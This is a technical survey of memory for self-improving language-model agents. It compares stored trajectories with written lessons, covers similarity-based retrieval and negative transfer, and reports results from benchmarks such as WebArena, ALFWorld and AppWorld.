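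On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working websites, adding workflows raised GPT-4's success rate from 15.0% to 35.5% with the same page format. The rewriting may not explain the gain, though, because success was 35.6% when Wang and colleagues instead used a simple rule that removed duplicate action sequences and invalid steps but otherwise left the sequences whole. On Mind2Web, which scores each step of a web task, the model-written workflows did slightly better, with 45.1% of steps correct compared with 43.4% for the rule.

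The researchers also turned workflows into functions that the agent could call in a single step. The share of correct steps rose to 46.4%, but the share of tasks with every step correct fell from 4.8% to 3.6%. Agents called the functions in only 18.5% of tasks. A fixed function can fail at a task like booking a flight. When a user types "New York", the website offers a list of nearby airports, and a function whose steps are set in advance can't look at the list and choose.

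### The case for lessons

Advocates of storing lessons argue that trajectories are long and full of details that don't apply to the next task. A lesson takes up less of the prompt and can apply to tasks that look different on the surface. It can also come from a failure, whereas a failed trajectory is a poor example to copy.

Dynamic Cheatsheet's results on the AIME maths competition seem to support this. On 133 problems from 2020 to 2024, curated lessons raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 6.7% to 40.6%. However, the better instructions alone, with an empty cheatsheet, raised it to 30.1%, and showing similar past answers word for word raised it to 39.1%, only two problems behind the curated lessons. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the version without retrieval scored 36.7%, compared with 23.3% for unedited answers, a difference of four problems.

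The unedited answers were also at a disadvantage because nothing had filtered out the wrong ones, so a pool with a verifier might have done better. Suzgun and colleagues also found that the curator sometimes replaced old entries with a note that the previous content had been preserved, without copying that content into the new text. Smaller models gained less, partly because they produced few correct solutions to learn from.

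*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives lessons more structure. Each lesson in its system, *ReMe*, includes when to use it, what to do, keywords, a confidence score and the tools involved. One lesson is for when a user wants to buy a stock but hasn't given a price. The agent should then look up the current price and use it in the order. Without such a lesson, an agent had made up a price for Apple shares.

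To build the initial pool, a model attempts each training task eight times. It then draws lessons from the best and worst attempts, and from the differences between them. Using another prompt, the model rejects lessons that are vague or inaccurate. On 150 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of tool use, Qwen3-8B's average success rate rose from 40.3% to 44.5% with lessons about key decisions, and to 43.0% with lessons that summarised every step of a trajectory. Both kinds of lesson were summaries, so this comparison doesn't test original trajectories.

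Whether a lesson came from a successful attempt mattered more. ReMe's success rate was 40.8% when it kept adding lessons from every new attempt, almost the same as with no memory, and 44.3% when it added lessons only from successful attempts. Cao and colleagues suggest that a single failed attempt often contains too little information to explain what went wrong. A stronger model also wrote more useful lessons. Using the original pool without later additions, Qwen3-8B scored 47.8% with lessons written by Qwen3-32B and 44.5% with its own.

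*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) makes the strongest case for learning from failures as well. After each task, the model judges whether it succeeded and writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. It is prompted to explain why a successful approach worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. The table compares the percentage of WebArena tasks solved with ReasoningBank, workflows, and Synapse, an earlier system that shows the agent past trajectories.

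| Model | No memory | Trajectories (Synapse) | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 46.5% of the shopping tasks with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures too, a difference of about six tasks. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the workflow method cannot extract lessons from failures.

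ReasoningBank also worked well despite errors in judging success. Its judge was right about 72.7% of shopping tasks, and results were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. This may be partly because a lesson can be sound even if the judge was wrong about the attempt. The agent also had to consider whether each lesson was relevant before each step.

### The case for trajectories

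Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue for keeping trajectories rather than lessons. Writing a lesson means judging which details matter, and a rule that worked in one task may depend on conditions that don't hold in the next. A system that keeps the trajectory can reconsider those conditions each time, because it still has the evidence that a lesson leaves out.

The researchers tested three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After every round, they froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. The table averages the final results over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

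| What the agent kept | Held-out success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Both | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Trajectories, with lessons made on demand and then discarded | 59.9% | 9.3 |

An agent with no memory averaged about 41%, so stored lessons still helped overall. Storing lessons alone did worse than storing trajectories alone in seven of the nine combinations, and so did storing both lessons and trajectories. But storing both worked best for Gemma-4-31B on ScienceWorld.

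The method in the last row is called *Anti-Persistence*. It keeps every trajectory with its outcome, including failures. Before each task, it uses them in one of four modes:

- *None* shows the agent up to five similar trajectories as they are.
- *Imitation* has the model extract useful patterns of action from successful trajectories.
- *Strategic* has it turn successful trajectories into a plan with subgoals.
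- *Corrective* has it read failed trajectories, with one success for contrast if available, and write rules about what to avoid.

After the task, the system stores the new trajectory and discards any guidance the model wrote for it. It also logs the mode and the outcome, which it uses to choose modes later. For a new task, it looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and scores each mode m as

score(m) = r(m) + c√(ln N / n),

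where r(m) is the average reward when the agent used that mode, N is the number of past tasks found, and n is how many of them used mode m. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small charge if the mode needed an extra call to the model. More similar and more recent tasks count for more in the average. The second term favours modes that the agent has rarely tried, and the constant c, set to 0.5, controls how strongly.

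In the paper's constructed example, the task is to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Corrective mode has an average reward of 0.65 on similar tasks, and two of the ten past tasks used it. Its score is therefore 0.65 + 0.5√(ln 10 / 2) = 1.19, the highest of the four modes. The model reads three failures and writes three rules: pick up the object before heating it, heat it before putting it on the table, and go straight to the microwave instead of searching the cupboards. The agent follows them and finishes in six steps.

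To test whether discarding the guidance matters, the researchers compared the method with a version that also stored the guidance for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

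Discarding helped in all four cases. On ALFWorld, Llama did slightly worse with stored guidance than with no memory (29.3%). The gains were smaller for Qwen, so stored lessons may do less harm when a stronger model writes and uses them.

Removing bad lessons didn't fully solve the problem. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson on WebShop, the success rate with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even an accurate lesson can distract an agent from its task. These figures lack estimates of random variation, so they are weaker evidence than the main comparison.

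The results seem to contradict ReasoningBank's, but neither paper tested the other's system, and the conditions were quite different. ReasoningBank went through a stream of web tasks once, and its page records were long enough to make trajectories awkward to use. The agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents* went through 500 training episodes, so a bad lesson had more time to do harm. Many of their tasks were also very similar, so a past trajectory often fitted the new task well. Lessons may be more useful when past and new tasks differ.

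A system can store both trajectories and lessons. ReasoningBank keeps the original trajectory in each entry alongside the lessons drawn from it, so an operator could discard those lessons and write new ones from the trajectory.

### How a deleted lesson can come back

A mistaken lesson in storage affects what an agent does, and the resulting trajectory enters the pool. A model that later draws lessons from that trajectory may arrive at the same mistaken lesson, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this *error reproduction*.

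Suppose the shop's pool contains the mistaken rule that every query on the joined tables needs DISTINCT. The assistant follows it when adding up March revenue. No two orders that month were for the same amount, so the total is right and the trajectory passes. An engineer then deletes the rule. A month later, the model reviews the successful trajectories, finds DISTINCT in all of them, and writes the rule again.

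The chance that this happens when the model writes a new lesson is a product of three probabilities:

q × α × η.

Here q is the chance that the trajectories the system reads include one produced with a faulty lesson in the prompt, α is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too, and η is the chance that the system stores that faulty lesson. With q = 0.3, α = 0.5 and η = 0.8, the result is 12%. Careful maintenance can lower any of the three. Anti-Persistence makes η zero by storing no lessons, but its temporary guidance can still shape trajectories that the model reads later.

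The paper's evidence for this mechanism is only an association. The researchers flagged a lesson as faulty if the agent's success rate on held-out tasks was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the lesson than when it didn't. For each new lesson, they then identified which stored lessons had been in the prompt when the agent produced the trajectories the new lesson was based on. In most of the six settings, new lessons were flagged more often if any of those earlier lessons had been flagged. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

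Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any inherited error. If two related lessons are both retrieved mainly for hard tasks, both will be flagged, even if their advice is sound. To test whether errors are inherited, researchers could plant a known faulty lesson, delete it after some rounds, and see whether it reappears more often than it arises in a run where it was never planted.

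### How agents misread their failures

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how faulty lessons arise. They chose tasks that a model had failed in all three attempts, and let it learn only from further failures. The model could not see whether an attempt had passed, but it could see error messages and other responses from the environment. They tested ReasoningBank and two systems that maintain written skills or guidance.

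Three people compared a sample of the resulting updates with the failed trajectories they came from. They found four kinds of error, and one update could contain several. The ranges in the table cover different models, systems and benchmarks.

| Error | Example | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmful step as a good one | Recording a search that used up the available steps as a successful strategy | 20–44% |
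| Blaming the wrong cause | Overlooking that the agent was on the wrong category page because the page had plausible filters | 25–53% |
| Losing the conditions | Taking a step needed only before starting another search and making it a rule for every results page | 20–35% |
| Giving harmful instructions | Advising agents to hand over a case after three failed explanations, although repairs remained possible | 23–43% |

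In one case, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. It then wrote a lesson telling agents to search every container of one type before trying the next type, and cited its own search as a successful example. The lesson would lead future agents to waste steps in the same way.

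Stronger models made fewer of these errors, but GPT-5.6 Sol still misidentified the cause of failure in 25% to 39% of its updates. The rates would probably be lower in a system with a reliable verifier, which would at least identify the failed attempts. The rates also don't apply to lessons drawn from successes, which the study did not examine in the same way.

Even correct lessons from failures didn't help much with new tasks. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified, agents did somewhat better on retries of tasks they had failed. But in four of five configurations, they did no better on held-out tasks than agents with no lessons, because the lessons were too closely tied to the original tasks.

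Successful trajectories improved performance on held-out tasks more than telling the agent what it had got wrong or letting it investigate the failure further. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the successes came from different, easier tasks. Still, a failure may rule out one approach without showing what a complete solution looks like. ReasoningBank's gain from failures doesn't conflict with this, since its agents also had lessons from successes.

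Like Reflexion, ReMe retries a failed task with a written lesson in the prompt, but it stores the lesson only if the retry succeeds, and it stops after three tries. This raised the success rate only slightly, from 44.3% to 45.0%, and a retry can succeed by luck. The safeguard is still sensible because it tests the lesson itself, which the check on the original attempt does not do.

### What to store for each kind of task

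The safest default is to store the verified solution in its original form and treat anything a model derives from it as replaceable. Which form to put in the prompt depends on the task.

| Task | What to show the model | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a label, such as a diagnosis | The query and the bare answer | Make sure the answer needs no explanation |
| Maths and other reasoning | The answer with concise reasoning | Test whether a reasoning model benefits at all |
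| The same calculation on changing inputs | Code with parameters | Run it on new inputs before storing it |
| Short agent tasks that resemble one another | Successful trajectories | Remove details that apply only to the old task |
| Long agent tasks | Lessons written for the current task, or excerpts from trajectories | Keep the full trajectory as evidence |
| Local conventions, such as country codes | A one-line rule | Have a person confirm the rule and its conditions |

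Making lessons on demand takes an extra model call, so it is hardest to justify for simple queries. Anti-Persistence offset the extra calls by finishing some tasks in fewer steps and by skipping the call when the trajectories were enough. However, it counted calls rather than tokens, and reading several long trajectories may use far more tokens than reading one stored lesson.

A permanent lesson makes sense when many queries depend on the same fact and someone can check it. At the shop, the engineer can confirm in a minute that the country column holds two-letter codes. Storing this as a lesson saves the assistant from working it out from old trajectories every day. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, lessons that GPT-5.5 wrote to be correct raised the success rate on 30 tasks involving everyday apps from 23% to 40%, while faulty versions lowered it to 20%.

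Failed trajectories belong in a separate store, where a model can read them for corrective advice but the system won't present them as solutions to copy. If storage is limited, they are the first thing to drop, because the evidence for learning from them is weaker.

### What to record with each entry

An entry also needs enough background for someone to judge it later. For the shop's question about Japan, a record might look like this:

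```
entry:           2
query:           How many customers in Japan placed an order in April?
answer:          SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id) ...
trajectory:      run-0002
check used:      analyst approved; not compared with the report
model version:   the exact version, not only the product name
date:            2026-05-11
examples shown:  entry 1
lessons shown:   none
```

Recording the check matters because entries labeled "passed" can differ greatly in reliability. If the engineer discovers that analysts have been approving answers without looking at them, she can use this field to find the entries that need a second check. The field should include the version of any test or judging prompt, since these change too.

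Recording the model version with each solution helps when a team switches models. A newer model may solve the old queries more clearly, or may no longer need examples for them. The engineer can rerun a sample of old entries and replace the ones the new model improves on.

The date helps find entries that came before a change in the environment. If in June the shop changes how it records countries, every earlier query that filters by country may now be wrong. The date should be when the entry last passed a check, and the record can keep the original date separately.

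The list of examples shown is the easiest field to leave out and the hardest to reconstruct. If entry 1 turns out to be wrong, the engineer can use the list to find entry 2, which may contain the same mistake. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou used such records to trace lessons through trajectories, and kept the identifiers of deleted lessons to keep the history complete. An example's presence in the list doesn't prove that it influenced the answer, but the engineer can use the list to decide which answers to check first.

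## Choosing which stored solutions to show for a new query

The usual method is to show the solutions to the past queries most similar to the new one. This generally works well, but a correct solution to a very similar query can still lead the model to a wrong answer.

### Retrieval step by step

The system embeds each query when storing it. When a new query arrives, the system embeds that too, calculates its cosine similarity with every stored query, and selects the k most similar.

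Suppose an analyst at the shop asks how many customers in Japan placed an order in April. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose this one is just (2, 2, 1), which has length √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3. The pool contains three questions:

| Stored question | Embedding | Dot product with (2, 2, 1) | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many orders did customers in Japan place in April? | (3, 2, 1) | 11 | 3.74 | 11 / (3 × 3.74) = 0.98 |
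| How many customers in Norway placed an order in March? | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 3 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Which products are out of stock? | (2, −2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 / (3 × 3) = 0.11 |

If k = 1, the prompt contains only the question about orders in Japan. Its SQL correctly counts every matching row, because each row is one order. If the model copies that counting method for the new question, it will count some customers twice. If k = 2, the prompt also contains the Norwegian query, which uses DISTINCT. That query is the better example, but it ranks lower because its country and month differ, even though those are the easiest parts to change.

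The system then has to fit the chosen entries into the prompt. It can go down the ranking and add each entry that fits in full in the remaining space, since a partial solution may be a bad example. It also has to order them, for instance with the most similar one last, directly before the new query.

Some entries, such as lessons, may have no attached query to compare with the new one. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had the model write a plan of four or five sentences for the new task and compared that plan with the stored lessons.

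Similarity is only a rough guide to usefulness. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) compared 60 sets of five demonstrations on each of seven tasks. The average rank correlation between how much a set looked like the test scenes and how often it succeeded was 0.10, where 1 would mean that more similar sets always did better. Each set had only ten trials, so most of the differences in success were due to chance, which would weaken any correlation. But the researchers also estimated how much each demonstration contributed to the sets that included it. In trials from new starting states, the demonstrations with the highest estimates did 22.6 points better than those with the lowest.

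### Once per task or at every step

An agent can retrieve examples once, using the task description, and keep them until it finishes, or it can retrieve again before every step, using its actions and observations so far. Retrieving at every step might find an example of what the agent is doing now, such as heating an egg, instead of one that matches the task as a whole. It also takes more computation, because whenever the examples near the start of the prompt change, the model has to process the prompt again instead of reusing stored computation.

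*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet et al., 2026) compared the two schedules using a small model, Ministral 3-8B. The trajectories came from scripted experts, not the model itself. Without retrieval, the agent succeeded at 4.5% of household tasks (ALFWorld) and 10.4% of simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). The table shows its success rates with retrieval.

| Trajectories shown | ALFWorld: once | ALFWorld: every step | ScienceWorld: once | ScienceWorld: every step |
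|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.3% | 41.0% | 26.6% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 53.4% | 34.7% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 63.8% | 33.6% | 35.2% |

Overall, the schedules did about equally well. But on the harder household tasks, with four trajectories, retrieving at every step scored 55.7%, while retrieving once scored 65.0%. Retrieving at every step also did worse in five of the six comparisons in which the pool contained only easy types of task and the agent faced hard ones. The researchers suggest that the cause is *context churn*, in which the agent's past actions stay in the prompt but the examples that led to them disappear. Retrieving once is therefore the better default, particularly if the pool may not contain a close match.

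### Selected trajectories compared with a fixed one

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, measured how much selection helps when the agent fills the pool itself. Their benchmark, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping, and checks the result of each task with software tests. GPT-4o went through 147 tasks in the usual loop, with one similar trajectory in each prompt. In later rounds it retried the tasks it had failed, and it eventually solved 141.

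The researchers then tested GPT-4o on 168 other tasks. They measured reliability as the share of tasks that the agent solved in repeated runs, and robustness as the share of scenarios in which it solved all three variants of a task.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Reliability | Robustness | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed trajectory, written by a person | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
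| One random trajectory from the pool | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The most similar trajectory | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two trajectories chosen as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

Replacing the fixed, handwritten trajectory with two selected ones raised reliability by 20.8 points and robustness by 23.2, but selection accounts for only part of this. Using a random trajectory from the agent's own pool instead of the handwritten one raised reliability by 3.0 points. Choosing the most similar trajectory added 13.6, and moving to a set of two added 4.2. For robustness, the same three changes added 7.1, 7.1 and 9.0 points. Choosing by similarity therefore produced most of the reliability gain, while much of the robustness gain came from using the agent's own trajectories and showing two of them.

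Set selection aims to choose trajectories that together cover the new task. If a task involves finding a receipt in an email and then paying a friend, the two most similar trajectories might both be about payments. Set selection gives less credit for covering the same part twice, so it is more likely to pick one about email and one about payments. Set selection raised robustness to 53.6%, from 50.0% when the system ranked trajectories individually with the same kind of similarity measure.

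Long trajectories use many tokens because the agent's prompt includes them at every step. Each additional trajectory added around 100,000 tokens per task, equivalent to including an 8,000-token trajectory at each of 12 steps. Showing two trajectories instead of one raised the average cost by 40%.

Short excerpts use fewer tokens than whole trajectories. At each step, the system compares the agent's latest thought with the thoughts in stored trajectories. It picks up to two matches and shows each matching step together with the one after it. The system puts these excerpts at the end of the prompt and removes them after the agent's next action. They generally improved performance while adding very few tokens, though they helped less than whole trajectories did. When the prompt already had two well-chosen trajectories, the excerpts made no difference (65.8% with or without them). They therefore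 make most sense as a replacement for a second trajectory.

### How many examples to show

The best number of examples depends on the model and the task. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on classifying software requirements and found that some got worse when given too many examples, even relevant ones. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that two Gemini models stopped improving on algebra problems at around 10 examples and mostly declined beyond 50. But the reasoning models that Chung and colleagues tested kept improving on maths as the number of examples rose to 128.

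Adding examples can lower accuracy before raising it. Dwivedi and Soni found that Llama 3.3 70B did much worse with a few examples than with none, then partly recovered with more. So a poor result with two examples doesn't prove that eight would also fail.

When a model answers a query in one call, k examples of L tokens each add kL tokens to the prompt. When an agent takes S steps, the examples are included at every step and add SkL tokens in total, minus any tokens saved if they help it finish in fewer steps. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues recommend increasing k until performance levels off, but used two trajectories in their later experiments because these gave most of the benefit with fewer tokens. An operator might try 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples for short SQL queries, and 0, 1 and 2 for long trajectories.

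The number of stored solutions shown can vary by task. In *LIMBO* (2026), a controller decides before each task how much computation to spend and which past trajectories to show, if any: recent ones in full, compressed ones, or retrieved ones.

### Order and variety

The order of the examples can matter almost as much as the choice of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten randomly drawn sets of examples for each dataset, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points between orders and 2.3 between sets. On tasks with free-form answers, such as maths problems, changing the examples had 46% more effect than changing their order. Because the sets were random, these results don't show how order compares with careful selection. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a 2022 study that found a larger effect, in which reordering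 alone moved accuracy by about 15% in either direction.

Testing many orderings of the examples on labelled questions can find a good one, but the best ordering for one set of maths problems did no better than a random ordering on another set. A retrieval system shows different examples for each query, so it has no fixed ordering to tune. The operator can still test a general rule, such as putting the most similar example first or last.

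Examples that are too alike waste space and may all lack the same thing. *Maximum marginal relevance* addresses this with a penalty like COSP's for resembling the examples already chosen. The score of a candidate x for a query q is

α · sim(x, q) − (1 − α) · max sim(x, s),

where s ranges over the examples chosen so far, and α sets the balance between similarity and variety. The first choice depends on similarity alone.

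Suppose the shop's pool also contains a question about how many orders customers in Japan placed in May. Its similarity is 0.95 to the new query and 0.99 to the stored question about April orders. Ranking by similarity alone with k = 2 would choose the April and May questions and leave out the Norwegian one. With α = 0.5, the May question scores 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.99 = −0.02. The Norwegian question, whose similarity to the April question is 0.89, scores 0.00 and is chosen second. The question about stock scores −0.08, so the rule doesn't choose an irrelevant example just because it differs from the first one chosen.

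Kapuriya and Ganguly (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, found that choosing diverse examples consistently improved results across different numbers of examples and measures of similarity. This may be particularly useful for reasoning models because they tend to copy from close matches.

### How a correct example can mislead

An example can be checked for correctness on its own, but whether it helps also depends on the query and the rest of the prompt. Qiu and colleagues define an example's usefulness as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it. That difference can be negative even for a correct example. In their experiments, mismatched examples did more harm to smaller models and on harder tasks.

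*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from ScienceWorld. An agent with no memory succeeded in the "find-living" family of tasks, but Hermes, an open-source agent that stores its experience, scored −100 with one model and −80 with a stronger one. Hermes had retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly, ending in a state that the benchmark penalises.

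Across all 23 ScienceWorld tasks, Hermes averaged 48.3 and 55.8 with the two models, while the agent with no memory averaged 75.7 and 80.6. Hermes may differ from that agent in more than its memory, so stored procedures may not have caused the whole gap. But text embeddings are poor at distinguishing opposite goals. "Heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies" both describe a change of state in the same material, so their embeddings may be very close.

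Kim and colleagues looked for harmful examples among coding tasks. Their agents retrieved three entries by cosine similarity, always from benchmarks other than the one being tested. With lessons, GPT-5-mini solved an average of 56.0% of tasks within three attempts, up from 52.3% with no memory. With trajectories it solved 53.4%, which fits the earlier suggestion that lessons are more useful when past and new tasks differ. The researchers then examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three kinds of *negative transfer*:

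- **Misleading similarity.** An entry looks relevant but has a different underlying structure, so the agent starts from wrong assumptions.
- **False confidence.** Advice about testing leads the agent to trust superficial checks of its own and overlook the actual requirements.
- **Misapplied good practice.** The agent sticks to a workflow that succeeded elsewhere, even where the new task needs something different.

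In one case, the agent had to write C++ functions that convert an age in seconds into years on each planet. It retrieved a workflow for creating an R file and used the same method to overwrite the existing C++ files without first checking their structure. In another case, the lesson was to check that the necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. The agent used this to justify a short trial run when the task required full training.

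An example can also go out of date. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten successful trajectories for each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. This lowered the success rate from 72.4% to 20.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 87.3% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5-72B.

The trajectories used an older form of some commands. Updating 19 of their 877 lines raised success to 82.1% for the smaller model and 88.1% for the larger one. Cutting the old trajectories to about 2,000 tokens without updating them gave only 23.1% and 80.6%, so their length wasn't the main problem. The smaller model scored 79.9% with new trajectories collected in the current format. A pool of the model's own answers is therefore less likely to have this problem at first, but it can become harmful as soon as someone changes the commands.

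### Showing nothing when nothing fits

The simplest safeguard is a minimum similarity score. In STRATA, the prompt includes no stored entries unless at least one scores 0.35 or higher. Gupta and colleagues use a minimum of 0.85 for their excerpts. The two scores come from different similarity measures, so neither is a general recommendation. An operator could look at fifty retrieved entries, mark the ones that would help with the new query, and set the minimum at the score below which useful entries become rare.

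A floor keeps out irrelevant examples but not misleading ones that look similar to the query. In the shop example, a floor of 0.5 would exclude the question about stock, but the question about orders in Japan would still rank first.

### Stating conditions and showing contrasts

Each entry can include a line on when to use it. One of STRATA's entries is for "deleting read Gmail threads, keeping only priority starred ones". At the shop, the Norwegian query could have the condition "use for counting customers, not orders". A model can then reject a retrieved entry. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) includes a selector that can skip retrieved entries. The paper tests the system on pairs of tasks that look alike, but in which a condition for reusing the earlier correction no longer holds.

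STRATA also labels each entry with the operation and the object involved. Its similarity score combines two embedding comparisons (weighted 0.40 and 0.25), the overlap of these labels (0.30) and the overlap of words (0.05). The label overlap is the number of shared labels divided by the number of distinct labels in the two sets combined. "Heat, tin" and "cool, tin" share one of three distinct labels, so the labels add 0.10 to the score, compared with 0.30 for a perfect match.

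The full STRATA system averaged 75.3 across the benchmarks, compared with 60.9 without the labels and 59.3 with only one text embedding. Worse retrieval may not explain the whole drop, because STRATA also uses the retrieval score to organise its memory.

Labels lower the rank of an opposite procedure but don't always exclude it. STRATA therefore links entries with opposite operations, using a short list of pairs (heat and cool, create and delete). If it retrieves one entry, it also shows the other with a warning not to confuse them. Showing both makes the important difference explicit to the model.

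| Links between opposite procedures | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| Placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| Created by rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

The improvement was largest where tasks often involve opposite operations, and small on WebArena's websites, where such operations are rare. Since these versions differ only in their links, comparing them gives better evidence than the comparison with Hermes. But neither pair on the list obviously covers finding a living thing, so the gains may come mainly from other tasks. The method also depends on someone listing the opposites in advance and on the warning changing the model's output. For the shop, an engineer could link counting customers to counting orders and show both queries side by side.

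### Adapting an example to the new task

To avoid passing on old names, dates and other values, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, have the model turn a stored trajectory into a short note for the current task. For the question about Japan, the note might be:

```
METHOD         Join customers to orders, filter by country and
               date, and count each customer once.
LOOK UP AGAIN  The country code and the first and last day.
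USE IF         The question is about customers, not orders.
CHECK          Test on a customer who ordered twice.
```

In a test on 2,391 tasks involving websites, workplace software and everyday apps, agents succeeded at 38.4% with no memory, 51.6% with a full trajectory and 62.3% with a note. Using notes also took about half as many tokens as using full trajectories, including the tokens used to write the notes.

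Notes had the greatest advantage over full trajectories when many details had changed. In those cases, agents shown the full trajectory wrongly reused an old value in 46.9% of tasks, compared with 10.9% for agents shown a note. Full trajectories raised success by 2.2 points over no memory, while notes raised it by 20.1. When no details had changed, full trajectories raised success by 26.9 points and notes by 29.6.

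A model can also help choose which entry to adapt. In the same study, embedding retrieval returned five candidates, and a model picked one after comparing their short descriptions with the new task. Success was 62.3% with this step and 56.1% when the agent used the top result. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on three coding benchmarks. The average was 63.0% with plain similarity, 59.8% when a model picked three entries out of twenty, and 60.8% when a model rewrote the retrieved entries for the new task.

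The difference between the pools may explain this. In *Beyond Retrieval*, every new task was a variation on a stored one, so the pool nearly always held a suitable entry to adapt. The coding agents could draw only on other benchmarks, and it was probably hard to tell before starting which general advice would help.

Adapting a stored solution doesn't always require a model. MATE, the remedy in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, uses fixed rules to remove old instructions, update known commands, and record each action with the situation before it and its effect. It scored 81.3% with the smaller model and 93.3% with the larger one, using about a tenth of the tokens of full trajectories. A plain list of the updated actions did almost as well, at 79.1% and 91.8%, with only 290 tokens. But on travel planning, where early choices constrain later ones, full trajectories did better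 than MATE's shortened ones.

The shop's SQL queries are short enough to show unchanged, with a line stating when to use them. Adapting a stored solution is more worthwhile for long agent trajectories, especially if names, dates or files change from task to task. The system should keep the original in the pool and discard the adapted version when the task ends, as with other guidance written on demand.

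## Running the loop over many queries

The operator has to decide in what order the system works through the queries and when a newly verified solution becomes available as an example. The system can answer queries one at a time as they arrive, go over a whole batch in several rounds, or build the pool of examples on practice tasks and freeze it before real use.

| Schedule | How it starts | When the pool grows | What a new entry can help |
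|---|---|---|---|
| One query at a time | Empty pool, so the earliest queries get no examples | After each accepted answer | Later queries |
| A batch in rounds | Empty pool, so the first round uses no examples | Throughout the rounds | Any query in the batch that is still unsolved |
| Practice, then a frozen pool | Usually a few human-written examples | Only during practice | Later practice tasks and every real query |

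### One query at a time

Self-StreamICL, the loop tested in StreamBench, handles queries in the order they arrive, which suits an assistant whose users want answers straight away. But an entry can help only later queries. If the shop's question about Japan arrives a day before the one about Norway, the assistant answers the Japan question without an example and never goes back to it.

The order of the queries therefore affects the result. Wu and colleagues shuffled their datasets, whose entries had no natural order, so similar queries were spread fairly evenly over each stream. Real queries may come in bursts. If analysts ask about refunds only in January, the pool will contain nothing relevant to their first few questions, however large it is by then.

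The period before the pool becomes useful is the *cold start*. Suppose examples raise accuracy by g points once the pool is useful, but the first n of T queries get no help. The average gain over the whole stream is then

g(1 − n/T).

With n = 50, a stream of 500 queries keeps 90% of the gain, while a stream of 100 keeps half. A long stream can make up for a slow start, but this doesn't help the first users.

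Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, tested whether an agent does better if it starts with a pool of stored trajectories. Their agent adds the trajectories that its own model judges successful to the pool, and a second model turns the retrieved ones into guidance for each new task. On 500 online shopping tasks, starting with 100 trajectories from training tasks instead of an empty pool changed the success rate from 32.8% to 32.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 50.5% to 50.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 45.4% to 44.1% with GPT-5.4. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

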